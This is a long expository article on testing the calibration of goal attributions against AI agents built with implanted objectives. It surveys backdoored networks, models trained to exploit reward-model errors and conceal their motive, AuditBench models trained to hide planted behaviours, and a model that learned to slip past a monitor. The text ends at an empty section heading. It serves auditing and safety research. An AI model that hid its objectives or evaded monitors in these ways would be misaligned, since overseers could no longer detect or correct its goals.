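# Checking the Calibration of Probabilistic Goal Attributions Against Agents with Implanted Objectives

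## What it means for a probability about an agent's goal to be calibrated

A goal attribution is a statement that an agent pursues a certain goal, for example that a mouse in a maze is after the cheese or that a trading program is trying to limit its losses. An agent here is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a piece of software. People attribute goals because this helps them predict what an agent will do next. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this practice the intentional stance. One treats a system as if it had beliefs and desires, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) points out that this is often a more efficient way to make high-level predictions than working from the details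 of the system's internals, and that it extends to situations that have not occurred.

People already attribute goals to AI systems, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established procedure exists for doing so reliably. Without certainty about an agent's goal, one can still assign a probability to each candidate. If those probabilities are calibrated, other people can take them at face value.

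As a running example, suppose an online shop uses an AI shopping assistant whose goal could be to serve the user by finding the product that best fits the request (U), to promote one brand (B), or to keep conversations short (S). Someone reads the assistant's transcripts and assigns a probability of 0.7 to U, 0.2 to B, and 0.1 to S. This person is the attributor, though a program or another AI model could also be one, and the three candidate goals are the hypothesis list. The probabilities add up to 1 because we assume that exactly one candidate is correct.

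### Why one behavior fits several goals

Suppose a customer asks for a cheap, reliable kettle. The favored brand happens to make the best one at that price, and the assistant recommends it immediately and ends the chat. The assistant would do this whether its goal was to serve the user, promote the brand, or end the conversation quickly, so even a thousand transcripts of this kind would not be enough to determine which goal it has.

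Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers an agent's reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) from its behavior, has made this ambiguity precise. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a theorem of Ng and Russell. Let R list the reward for each state of the environment, and let π be the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state. Then π is optimal for R exactly when, for every action a,

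(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. In words, no departure from the policy in any state would gain the agent anything. Since these are linear inequalities in R, the rewards that satisfy them fill a whole region, and in general there are infinitely many. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly call the reward function only partially identifiable from a policy.

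Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) differ only in their units and produce the same optimal behavior in every environment. No experiment can rule out that an agent has the same reward everywhere, because any behavior is optimal under such a reward. The more interesting ambiguity is between goals for which the same action is optimal in the observed environment but different actions are optimal in others. Amin and Singh show that a small number of well-chosen environments can remove this ambiguity if the observer can design them freely and the agent acts optimally in each. For the shopping assistant, a useful environment would be one where the favored brand's kettle is poor value or where a good answer takes ten questions.

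Arghal and colleagues observe that those conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. Several candidate goals are therefore usually consistent with the evidence, and there is good reason to keep them. Earlier methods in inverse reinforcement learning used some rule to pick a single reward from those consistent with the evidence, but Amin and Singh illustrate how a second experiment can refute that reward and leave others possible. An attributor who ruled out B after the kettle transcripts would have the same problem when the assistant started recommending bad kettles, while one who kept B at 0.2 could raise its probability. Probabilities also distinguish between candidates that are all consistent with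 the evidence. For example, an assistant that recommends products at random could produce a thousand sensible recommendations, but is very unlikely to.

### Calibration

An attributor is calibrated if, among all the attributions made at a given probability, that same proportion is true. For every value p that the attributor uses,

P(goal is G | stated probability p) = p.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), a paper on AI agents that report their own chances of success, attributes a version of this condition, with "success" in place of "goal is G", to Dawid (1982). It rejects the condition as too weak for its purpose and adopts a stricter one, which requires each report to equal the true chance of success in that case.

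The probability on the left is a frequency over a population of agents. Suppose the attributor examines many shopping assistants and gives U a probability of 0.7 for a hundred of them. The attributor is calibrated at that level if about seventy of the hundred serve the user, and overconfident if only fifty-two do. Likewise, about one in five of the attributions at 0.2 should be true, and about one in ten of those at 0.1.

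A single judgment therefore cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated. If the assistant in the example turns out to promote the brand, 0.7 for U was not necessarily a mistake. A calibrated attributor who says 0.7 will be wrong in three cases out of ten, and this may have been one of them.

Calibration also depends on which agents are in the population. Suppose an attributor relies on one sign, an unprompted mention of the brand in the assistant's first reply, and that 60% of brand-promoting assistants show it, compared with 20% of the others. If half of all assistants promote the brand, 75% of those that show the sign are promoters, so an attributor who gives them a probability of 0.75 is exactly right. If only one assistant in ten promotes the brand, the figure falls to 25%, and 0.75 is far too high even though the sign and the attributor's reasoning are the same.

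Calibration depends on the question as much as on the population. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse wants cheese, this piece of cheese, or merely to stave off hunger. One can always add a condition to the description of a goal, and behavior may not reveal whether the condition belongs there. An attributor could be well calibrated on the choice among U, B and S but very poorly calibrated on whether the assistant promotes everything the brand sells or only its expensive models. A report that calls an attributor calibrated is therefore not very informative unless it states both the question and the population.

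### Discrimination

An attributor can easily be calibrated without being useful. Suppose half of a set of assistants promote the brand, and the attributor assigns each one a probability of 50% without reading a transcript. Half of those attributions are true, so the calibration is perfect, but they give the shop no reason to remove one assistant before another.

They lack discrimination, the extent to which the probabilities separate true attributions from false ones. Probabilities can discriminate well without being calibrated. An attributor who says 0.6 for every assistant that promotes the brand and 0.4 for every one that does not has sorted them perfectly, but the probabilities are much too close to 0.5, since the attributions at 0.6 are always true and those at 0.4 never are. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026), which studies AI agents' confidence in their own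 success, also reports improvements in calibration and discrimination separately.

A case between the lazy attributor and the perfect one is harder to spot. Suppose that 95% of kitchenware assistants and 45% of electronics assistants serve the user, that there are equally many of each, and that the attributor says 0.7 for all of them. Seventy percent do serve the user, so the attributor passes despite ignoring a usable difference between the two groups. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* points out that a reporter can satisfy the usual checks by pooling unlike cases. These checks include the reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. The paper's experiments therefore compare each report with the true chance of success on that task. Testers of goal attributions can seldom do that, because each agent either has the goal or lacks it, so they have to measure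 discrimination alongside calibration.

### Where the answer key comes from

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check the next day whether it rained, but there is no similar way to check what goal a shopping assistant was pursuing. The shop can collect more transcripts, but these are the same kind of evidence the attributor has already used. Having a second expert read them would show only whether two people agree.

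In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) ran into the same obstacle with methods for detecting deception by AI systems. Testing a detector requires cases that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers don't have them. Part of their explanation is that beliefs, desires and actions are related, so that knowing two of them often lets an observer infer the third. An animal's desires are usually clear, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so an observer can infer its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires are uncertain, and researchers have to infer both from actions alone.

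Implanted objectives provide the known answers needed to check calibration. An experimenter builds, trains or prompts a goal into an agent and records the goal before the attributor sees anything. These agents range from simple planners with a goal in their code to language models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further on selected examples. For example, an experimenter could train thirty of a hundred shopping assistants to promote a particular brand, and would then know the correct answer for each of the hundred.

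The answer key is less reliable than it looks, because training may not implant the intended goal. Smith and colleagues hoped that fine-tuned models would solve the labeling problem but ended up doubtful. They suggest that a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably executing a trained response and has no goal concerning what Alice believes. Training on documents that assert a false fact only sometimes implants the belief, and checking whether it did requires the same methods as for any other model. Likewise, an assistant trained on transcripts full of praise for one brand may have learned only to praise its kettles, and not to promote the brand more generally.

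These doubts are most serious for strategic deception, where the label depends on why the model did what it did. They do not apply to the narrower question of which objective the experimenter tried to implant, which has a recorded answer. That record answers the shop's question only if a separate check shows that the objective took hold.

### Whether there is a fact to be right about

All of this assumes that an agent has some goal for the attributor to be right or wrong about. One objection is that software has no goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats this as an old reflex and replies that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. It also grants that definitions of goal and belief precise enough for measurement have yet to be developed.

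Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals is useful, but hold that several interpretations of one system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. A mathematical result gives this view some support. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) defines an interpretation as an environment the system supposedly believes it is in, together with an event that counts as success. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behavior is the best possible way to make success happen at least once in that environment. The paper shows that every system has a permissible interpretation, though perhaps a trivial one, and that most have many. Because an interpretation specifies both beliefs and goals, a different goal can often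 explain the same behavior if the beliefs are changed too. For example, an assistant that keeps recommending the same brand may be promoting it, or may be serving the user in the mistaken belief that the brand is the best.

A slight change of wording can change what a language model does. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. They also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that there is no determinate fact about how such concepts apply to these systems. One reply they consider to the instability problem is that each session with a model produces a separate agent with its own goals. Anyone who accepts this reply should count each session as an agent in a calibration test, rather than each model.

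Instrumentalists hold that an attribution is a tool for predicting behavior and needs no deeper fact behind it. On Dennett's criterion, quoted in List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is by definition an intentional system. Smith and colleagues take a graded version of this view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming that belief helps predict what the system does. List prefers a realist reading, in which predictive and explanatory success is evidence that the agency is real, much as the success of explanations that invoke gravity is evidence for gravity.

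Calibration makes sense on either view, but it means something different on each. A realist can read the formula above literally, with the goal as a property of the agent and the experimenter's record as good but fallible evidence of it. An instrumentalist has to replace "the goal is G" with an observable claim, for instance that G predicts the agent's choices in a fixed set of new situations better than any other candidate on the list. One can then count how often that claim is true among attributions made at 0.7. On the instrumentalist's reading, two candidates that yield the same predictions everywhere count as one.

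If there is no fact about an agent's goal, an attribution is neither true nor false and can't be scored. A fine-grained question may lack an answer even when a coarser one has one. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work without a keycard and says that it is at home. The person plainly believes that, but there may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Similarly, an assistant could clearly favor a brand without there being a fact about whether it favors the brand's sales or its reputation. The hypothesis list should therefore separate only those goals that would produce different behavior. The test can go ahead without settling the philosophical dispute, because on any of these views, what an experimenter trained an agent to do is a matter of historical record. The dispute matters again for the target system, because nobody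 knows its goal and no such record exists.

To test calibration, the experimenter first fixes the question, the hypothesis list and the population. The experimenter then builds test agents with recorded objectives, along with clean controls prepared in the same way but without the implanted objective, and checks that each objective took hold. The attributor, who has not seen the records, assigns a probability to every hypothesis for every agent. The experimenter then uses the records to score these probabilities and compare them with observed frequencies. If the attributor is overconfident, the experimenter fits a correction and tests it on agents not used in the fitting.

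## Building the set of test agents

An experimenter who wants to test an attributor must first decide what kind of agent to build. Agents whose goals are easy to know for certain are not much like the systems people worry about, while more realistic agents cost more to build and have less certain goal labels.

### Kinds of test agent

The easiest test agent to label is a coded planner, a program that searches for the actions that score highest under a reward function in its own source code. Anyone can read the goal there, and once one planner works, making a thousand more with different rewards takes little effort. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) describes a system either as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, which optimizes some function, and uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each description from behavior alone. It illustrates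 the method with the path of an object in a toy grid world. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the behavior of simple grid-world agents from their earlier moves. Tests on such agents can expose mistakes in an attributor's arithmetic, but they can't show how it would cope with an agent that talks, makes mistakes or has a reason to hide its goal.

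In reinforcement learning, the experimenter still writes the reward, but training adjusts a neural network to collect as much of it as possible. The label is a little less reliable, since the network may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward. For example, a robot whose target always stood by the north wall might have learned to drive north. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a simulated robot, trained with reinforcement learning, that has to reach a green target without touching a red obstacle. The simulation places the robot, target and obstacle at random, which rules out that shortcut.

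Their report is the final account of TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence community's research agency on networks with backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In the robot's case, the trigger was the movement of some bystanders. The robot headed for the target while they wandered at random, but training reversed the reward when they flanked or tailed it, so it learned to pursue the obstacle instead. In a grid-world memory task, the trigger was a pattern of colors on the walls, which changed the reward from R to 1 − R. These agents have something close to an implanted goal, because the trigger switches them from one reward to its opposite. The word "goal" fits less well for an image classifier that mislabels any picture with a certain patch in it. In both cases, the experimenter can confirm the label by presenting the trigger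 and counting the responses. Ideally, a backdoored agent behaves exactly like a clean one until the trigger appears, so an attributor who has seen only ordinary behavior should report a probability close to the base rate, the share of agents in the set that have the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report that the 714 agents in one grid-world round of TrojAI take up less than a quarter of a gigabyte, while the 24 models in the first language-model round take up more than 300 gigabytes. TrojAI's evaluators also set aside 28,235 models that were surplus or not accurate enough to release, more than the 19,264 in the finished datasets. An experimenter should therefore plan to train more agents than the test set will include.

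Fine-tuned language models most closely resemble the systems whose goals people want to know. They can hold conversations and conceal things, and their objective is stored in their weights, where an attributor can't simply read it. Their labels are also the most doubtful, for the reasons Smith and colleagues gave about trained responses and implanted beliefs, so each label needs a separate check that the objective took hold. They are also less realistic in one respect, because somebody implanted the objective directly. TrojAI's evaluators tried to get one kind of hidden goal to arise on its own. They trained agents in simple environments that rewarded a "treacherous turn", Nick Bostrom's term for an agent that behaves well until its observers can no longer stop it. None of the agents developed the behavior naturally, although the team could easily produce it by poisoning the training data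 or having an agent imitate examples.

The easiest way to give a language model a hidden aim is to write it into the system prompt, the block of instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of test agents described below, used such a prompt to generate training data. The prompt instructs a model to play a fictional assistant in an auditing game, display a given quirk where relevant, and deny everything if challenged. The experimenter knows exactly what the prompt contains but can be less sure what the model's goal is, since the model could be pursuing the quirk or just following instructions. The aim is also written in the prompt, so a clever question may get the model to repeat it. Prompted agents are good for rehearsing a calibration test and for adding many goals with little effort, but they resemble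 a deployed product with secret instructions more than a model whose training went wrong.

### One motive behind 52 habits

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a fine-tuned test agent with an unusually strong label. Developers such as Anthropic train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second AI that scores the chatbot's responses by imitating human judgments. Reward models make errors, and a chatbot that knew about these errors could exploit them for higher scores. The researchers set out to build a chatbot that does this deliberately.

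The researchers first invented 52 biases of reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes that include chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette. They then trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on AI-written documents that present all 52 biases as real. Next they trained it to exploit 47 of the biases, but not the other five. By this point the model readily admitted that it wanted high scores, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal why it exploited the biases, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

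The label is strong because the second step left out five of the biases. The 52 habits have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models rate them highly. A model that had only memorized habits would show only the 47 it had practiced. This one exploited the other five as well, and Anthropic concludes that it does whatever it believes reward models rate highly. The same design could be used with the shopping assistant that may have learned only to praise one brand's kettles. An experimenter could train it to promote the brand's kettles, toasters and irons, give it documents about the rest of the range, and see what it does when a customer asks for a blender.

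Anthropic then used the model in a blind auditing game. The team that trained it worked behind an information barrier and gave the model to four auditing teams that did not know what was wrong with it. Three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. After investigating freely, each team was given one of the 52 behaviors and had to explain its root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to say that the model was exploiting reward-model errors and give the full list of biases. The three teams with training data succeeded by finding the small part of it that described the biases, which in one case took a single researcher 90 minutes. The fourth team failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real system's training data may not contain a compact explanation of its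 faults.

The game shows that a blind test of goal attribution is practical, but it did not test calibration. The teams gave explanations without probabilities. They also all examined the same agent, so even if they had given probabilities, there would have been only one true answer to compare them with. Finally, the teams knew that the agent had some defect, so they never had to consider the possibility that it had none.

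Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the agent on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a language model that anyone can download. (A model organism is an AI model that researchers give an undesirable trait to study it.) They reused Anthropic's documents but replaced the reinforcement learning, which needs complex infrastructure, with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. To get the pairs, they sampled several responses to each prompt and had another model count how many of the biases that applied to the prompt each response exploited. They paired the two highest-scoring responses with the two lowest. They held out five biases for testing by removing any example where one of them applied. Finally, they taught the model to keep its objective secret by applying the same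 method to responses that revealed or concealed it.

Two auditing techniques drew less evidence from the replica than from the original. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, in the hope that it will reveal more in that role. The second has it continue a third-person description of its odd behavior. Anthropic's researchers got information about the biases from the original in 1.2% of samples with the first technique and 11.4% with the second. Sheshadri and colleagues got almost none from the replica with either. Agents with the same recorded objective can therefore yield very different amounts of evidence, so a test set needs several agents for each goal, built in different ways.

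### AuditBench

AuditBench provides that variety. Sheshadri and colleagues again started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and trained it to play PRISM-4, a fictitious assistant, with one of 14 hidden behaviors. One version favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, another steers conversations to make the user emotionally attached, and others invent citations on AI safety or become drastically peppier as a conversation goes on. The researchers used two methods to instill each behavior and two to train the model not to confess it, producing 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

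The researchers used two methods to instill behaviors. The first trained the model on demonstrations, in which a version of Claude played PRISM-4 under the secret system prompt described above while an automated pipeline generated scenarios and conversed with it. Some scenarios were borderline cases where the behavior should not appear, included to distinguish it from similar behaviors. This produced 3,000 conversations per behavior, and the researchers added 3,000 ordinary ones so that the model would act normally most of the time. The second method replaced demonstrations with 40,000 generated documents per behavior about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it. Training on these documents was enough to make the model show the behavior whenever its system prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

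Sheshadri and colleagues found that, before any training against confession, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on demonstrations on about 9%. To make the models more secretive, the researchers used an automated pipeline to extract confessions and had another model rewrite those responses without the revealing parts. They trained half of the 56 models on the rewritten responses without the original confessions. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from both good and bad examples, so the original confessions could serve as bad ones. Both procedures included further demonstrations of the behavior to keep it from fading as the models learned to hide it.

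The attributor in AuditBench is an investigator agent, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) that questions a target PRISM-4 model using tools the researchers provide. The researchers tell the investigator that they have planted a behavior in the target and ask it to identify the behavior. After generating 25,000 tokens, the investigator has to reduce its findings to ten predictions, and another language model checks whether any of them captures the planted behavior. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, and found that its success depended heavily on how they had trained the target.

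A calibration test could reuse most of this, but not the scoring. The investigator records its confidence in each candidate, but the score doesn't depend on it, so one correct prediction and nine wrong ones count as a success whether the investigator was almost certain of the correct one or included it to fill the list. Many of the 14 behaviors are also habits more than goals. Seeking a user's attachment is clearly an aim, but growing peppier could be a matter of style. To score attributions of goals, an experimenter would have to choose the behaviors that involve a goal, or build in a common motive as Anthropic did.

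### Drawing the goals and setting the base rate

AuditBench gives every behavior the same number of models, which is convenient for comparing tools. For calibration, the experimenter also has to specify which population the test agents represent. The simplest method is to draw each agent's goal at random from a chosen distribution. For the shopping assistants, the experimenter might give each new agent a 30% chance of being trained to promote the brand, a 20% chance of being trained to keep conversations short, and a 50% chance of having no implanted objective.

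Drawing each agent's objective separately is better than fixing the number of agents with each objective. If the attributor knows that exactly thirty of a hundred assistants promote the brand and has confidently identified thirty, it can infer that the rest do not. With separate draws, the number of promoters varies between sets, and one agent's label gives no information about another's.

The experimenter should also draw each agent's training method independently of its goal. If all the brand promoters had learned from documents and all the other assistants from demonstrations, an attributor could score very well just by recognizing the training method. AuditBench avoids this by combining every behavior with all four of its training methods. Agents that share a base model and a training method still resemble one another, so the test has fewer independent cases than agents.

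Whether to tell the attributor the base rate depends on what the test is meant to measure. Suppose half the assistants promote the brand, and the attributor finds evidence that is nine times as probable if an assistant is a promoter as if it is not. The prior odds are 1 to 1, so the correct probability is 0.9. An attributor who has not been told the base rate and guesses that one assistant in ten is a promoter starts from odds of 1 to 9 and arrives at 0.5. This attributor has weighed the evidence correctly but will look badly underconfident. Disclosing the base rate removes this error, so the test measures how well the attributor weighs evidence. Keeping it secret also tests the attributor's prior guess, which is more realistic, since nobody will tell the attributor the base rate for a target system. An experimenter who keeps it secret should at least ask for the attributor's guess before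 showing any evidence, in order to distinguish errors in the guess from errors in weighing the evidence.

### Clean controls and decoys

AuditBench in effect discloses a base rate of 100%, because none of its 56 models is a clean control. Sheshadri and colleagues did measure how often the untrained Llama model shows each behavior, but only as a baseline for the strength of the behaviors, and they did not include that model in the audits. Their results therefore measure how often the investigator finds a behavior that is present, but not how often it would report one that is absent, so an investigator that regards every model as suspicious is not penalized.

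Evidence from AuditBench suggests that false reports would be common. One of its tools adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more honest, but the adjusted models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads. AuditBench also encourages the investigator to finish with close to the maximum number of candidates if the evidence supports that many. Given a clean control, an investigator with the same instructions might well return a long list of plausible accusations. For a calibration test, the hypothesis list therefore needs an entry for "no implanted objective", which is the correct answer for the clean controls.

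An untrained model is a poor control because training has side effects unrelated to the objective. For example, about 11% of the training pairs for AuditBench's first KTO models had a user's message where the assistant's response should have been, so the models learned to continue past the end of their own turn and make up the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the transcripts they scanned, and all but five of the 2,240 affected transcripts came from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If the set had included untrained models as controls, an attributor could have learned to identify them by the absence of this defect, without learning anything about goals. Clean controls should therefore go through the same pipeline with the same quantity of data, including the training against confession. For a model that learned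 its behavior from 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, the control would be trained on 40,000 documents about an unremarkable PRISM-4.

Controls also have to be competent. False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a clean network that consistently misclassifies one kind of image looks much like one with a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that the evaluators therefore made their models as accurate as they could, and that the detection teams still had to filter out errors that their methods had flagged as backdoors. Similarly, a clean shopping assistant that recommends the wrong kettle because it misreads prices could look like a brand promoter.

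Some of these confusions are worth creating on purpose by including decoys, which are test agents that resemble one with a certain goal but don't have it. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. When the investigator had this model write user messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the right answer. A good decoy would be a model trained on just as many conversations with Anthropic researchers that gives them ordinary feedback. An attributor who relied only on the invented users would wrongly attribute the goal to the decoy, but comparing the feedback would prevent this mistake. A decoy for the shopping assistants might recommend the brand constantly because its catalog contains little else.

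Agents with other implanted goals can also act as decoys. AuditBench's investigator sometimes took descriptions of the increasingly peppy model as evidence of sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Other models in the set flatter the user or defer to mistaken opinions, so an attributor would have had good reason to spread probability over these similar behaviors. A test that includes several similar behaviors can reward that caution.

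A clean control has no implanted objective, but it may still have quirks from its base model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove such quirks and acknowledge that an investigator may report real problems that nobody planted. If ordinary Llama already flatters users, an attributor who correctly reports flattery in a control will be marked wrong. The experimenter can reduce this problem by measuring beforehand how often the controls show each behavior on the hypothesis list, and by asking specifically about what the training added.

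### Sealing the set and blinding the attributors

AuditBench is public, including its training data and prompts, so that other researchers can build on it. This makes its answers public too. Each of the 14 behaviors belongs to four of the 56 models, so an investigator that knew the list could name the same ten behaviors every time and be right about 40 of the models, or 71%, without questioning any of them. The best set of tools in the study reached 58%. A language model trained on the paper could have this advantage without anyone noticing.

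TrojAI kept its test models from the people whose methods it was testing. According to Reese and colleagues, each team uploaded its detector as a container, a file that holds a program along with all the software it needs. Computers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the container on the hidden models, with no connection to the internet, and returned the scores. A small server with models from the public training set let teams check whether their containers would run. The organizers considered sending out the test models and collecting the answers, but decided against it for two reasons. Teams could have worked on the models by hand, when the organizers wanted automatic methods, and inspecting a model's inputs and outputs might have revealed how the backdoors worked.

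Scores reveal information about the test models even when the models are sealed. In TrojAI, teams could submit about every 12 hours, and by keeping the changes that raised their score they could gradually fit a detector to models they had never seen. The evaluators therefore kept another hidden collection, the holdout set, to measure how much of a team's success came from this. A calibration test is equally vulnerable, because an attributor who learns after each round that the probabilities were too high will lower them for that particular set. The experimenter should collect every probability before releasing any result, and keep a second sealed set for any second attempt.

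Sealing individual agents is not enough if the attributor has practiced on others with the same goals and training. AuditBench developed its tools on 12 of its 56 models, which covered six of the behaviors and only one of the two methods of training against confession. It left out the other eight behaviors and all the models trained with the second method, KTO. A calibration test can use a similar division and report results separately for familiar goals, new goals, and new training methods. In the shopping example, attributors might practice on assistants that promote a brand or cut conversations short, all trained on demonstrations. The sealed set would then add assistants that favor high-margin products, and some that learned their objective from documents.

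NIST's arrangement works when the attributor is a program. A human attributor needs to talk to the agent, but can do so through a connection that the experimenter controls, without receiving the model. The agents' names and settings must not reveal their objectives. In AuditBench, every model is called PRISM-4 and has the same system prompt, which doesn't mention the implanted behavior. The people who built the agents should also stay out of the sessions, as they did behind Anthropic's information barrier, because a hint about where to look could improve an attribution without showing up in the data.

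Once a human team has learned the answer for an agent, it can't judge that agent again, so each round of feedback uses up test agents. An experimenter can restart an AI attributor with no memory of earlier attempts and test it on the same agents many times. These repeated runs show how much its probabilities vary, but checking whether they are calibrated still requires new agents.

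## Checking that each agent has the objective it was given

The answer key is correct only if each test agent acquired the objective recorded for it. Anthropic's researchers call this the central difficulty in building such agents, because they can train a model to show specific behaviors but don't control which objective it learns from them.

### How a label can be wrong

The simplest failure is that the agent doesn't adopt the objective. This was true of Anthropic's chatbot at one stage. After training on the documents about reward-model biases, it gave the correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the biases an average probability of 90%, compared with 42% for the original model. Yet it exploited the biases no more often than the original did. The researchers had put a tag in front of every document so that the model would not imitate the documents in conversation, and when they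 left the tag out, the biased behavior increased. An experimenter who tested only the chatbot's knowledge would have labeled it a reward-seeker too early.

An agent can also learn a different goal that fits the same training, a failure known as goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still cleared obstacles skillfully but often ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made this much rarer. If the experimenter had recorded "get the coin" as the goal, an attributor who correctly answered "reach the end"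 would have lost points.

In other cases the agent learns a habit with no goal behind it. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need to go out. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs to go out, or it may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. They raise the same doubt about a language model that summarized loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and the model came to describe applicants of other nationalities in more critical language. The model might have been planning to get past the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training environment was so narrow.

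Finally, an agent can have the intended objective and others besides. Anthropic defines having an objective as behaving consistently with pursuing it across a wide variety of settings, including some that did not occur in training. The definition explicitly allows the agent to have other objectives, even conflicting ones. Backdoors can similarly have additional triggers. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that some image classifiers trained to misbehave when a color filter covers the picture also misbehave when someone pastes a colored polygon onto it. An attributor who named the polygon as the trigger would have found a real behavior missing from the answer key.

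### Flaws that nobody implanted

Clean controls can be mislabeled too. A network nobody has tampered with may learn a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans, or natural vulnerabilities when they want to avoid implying that somebody intended them.

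TrojAI's evaluators took each team's best detector and selected as candidates the clean models that at least half of the teams had misjudged. Over the first twelve rounds, they found 126 candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, with 14% in the two worst rounds. They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of models. In some rounds the candidates had gone through stronger adversarial training, which makes a network more resistant to inputs designed to mislead it. In one round, half of the 36 candidates were trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets. These patterns did not hold in every round, and the detectors correctly cleared many other models with the same settings.

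Several detectors can be wrong about a model that has no flaw, so the evaluators also searched for flaws directly. They computed image patches that would make each traffic-sign classifier from round 11 misread a sign, focusing on patches that covered 5–15% of the sign, about the size of the implanted triggers. Some of these patches matched an implanted trigger. Excluding those, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no patch of that size worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the implanted triggers worked almost always. Reese and colleagues conclude that the division into clean and poisoned models still holds. That is reasonable for round 11, but the detectors had misjudged only one of that round's 108 clean models, so the result doesn't explain the errors in rounds where they misjudged 14%.

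The evaluators also tried a statistical search for circumstances that change a clean model's error rate without changing the correct answer. Take all the images of one class, and suppose that n of them share some circumstance and n′ do not. If p and p′ are the model's error rates on the two groups, and p* is its error rate on both together, the score is

z = (p − p′) / √[p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)].

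A score far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. For a satellite-image classifier with 67% accuracy, images of military facilities taken between 8 and 9 a.m. scored −14.3 against those taken at other times. The evaluators chose the time window that gave the most extreme score, which exaggerates the result, but not nearly enough to explain a score this far from zero. The hour itself may not be responsible, since images from that hour may also come from different places. An experimenter could use the same formula to check whether a clean shopping assistant recommends the brand unusually often in certain conversations, such as those about gifts.

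For language models, Reese and colleagues define natural trojans as harmful behaviors learned from patterns in untampered data, but they don't count any. Their experiments examined implanted triggers. These included two versions of the language model Gemma 2, one that became condescending when a prompt contained the word "thick" and another that did so for "seriously". On two sets of five prompts, each version gave its own trigger word more attention than a clean model did. Attention measures how much a model draws on one word when processing others. These results show what a known trigger looks like from inside a model, but not how many supposedly clean language models have triggers of their own.

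### Measuring whether the behavior appeared

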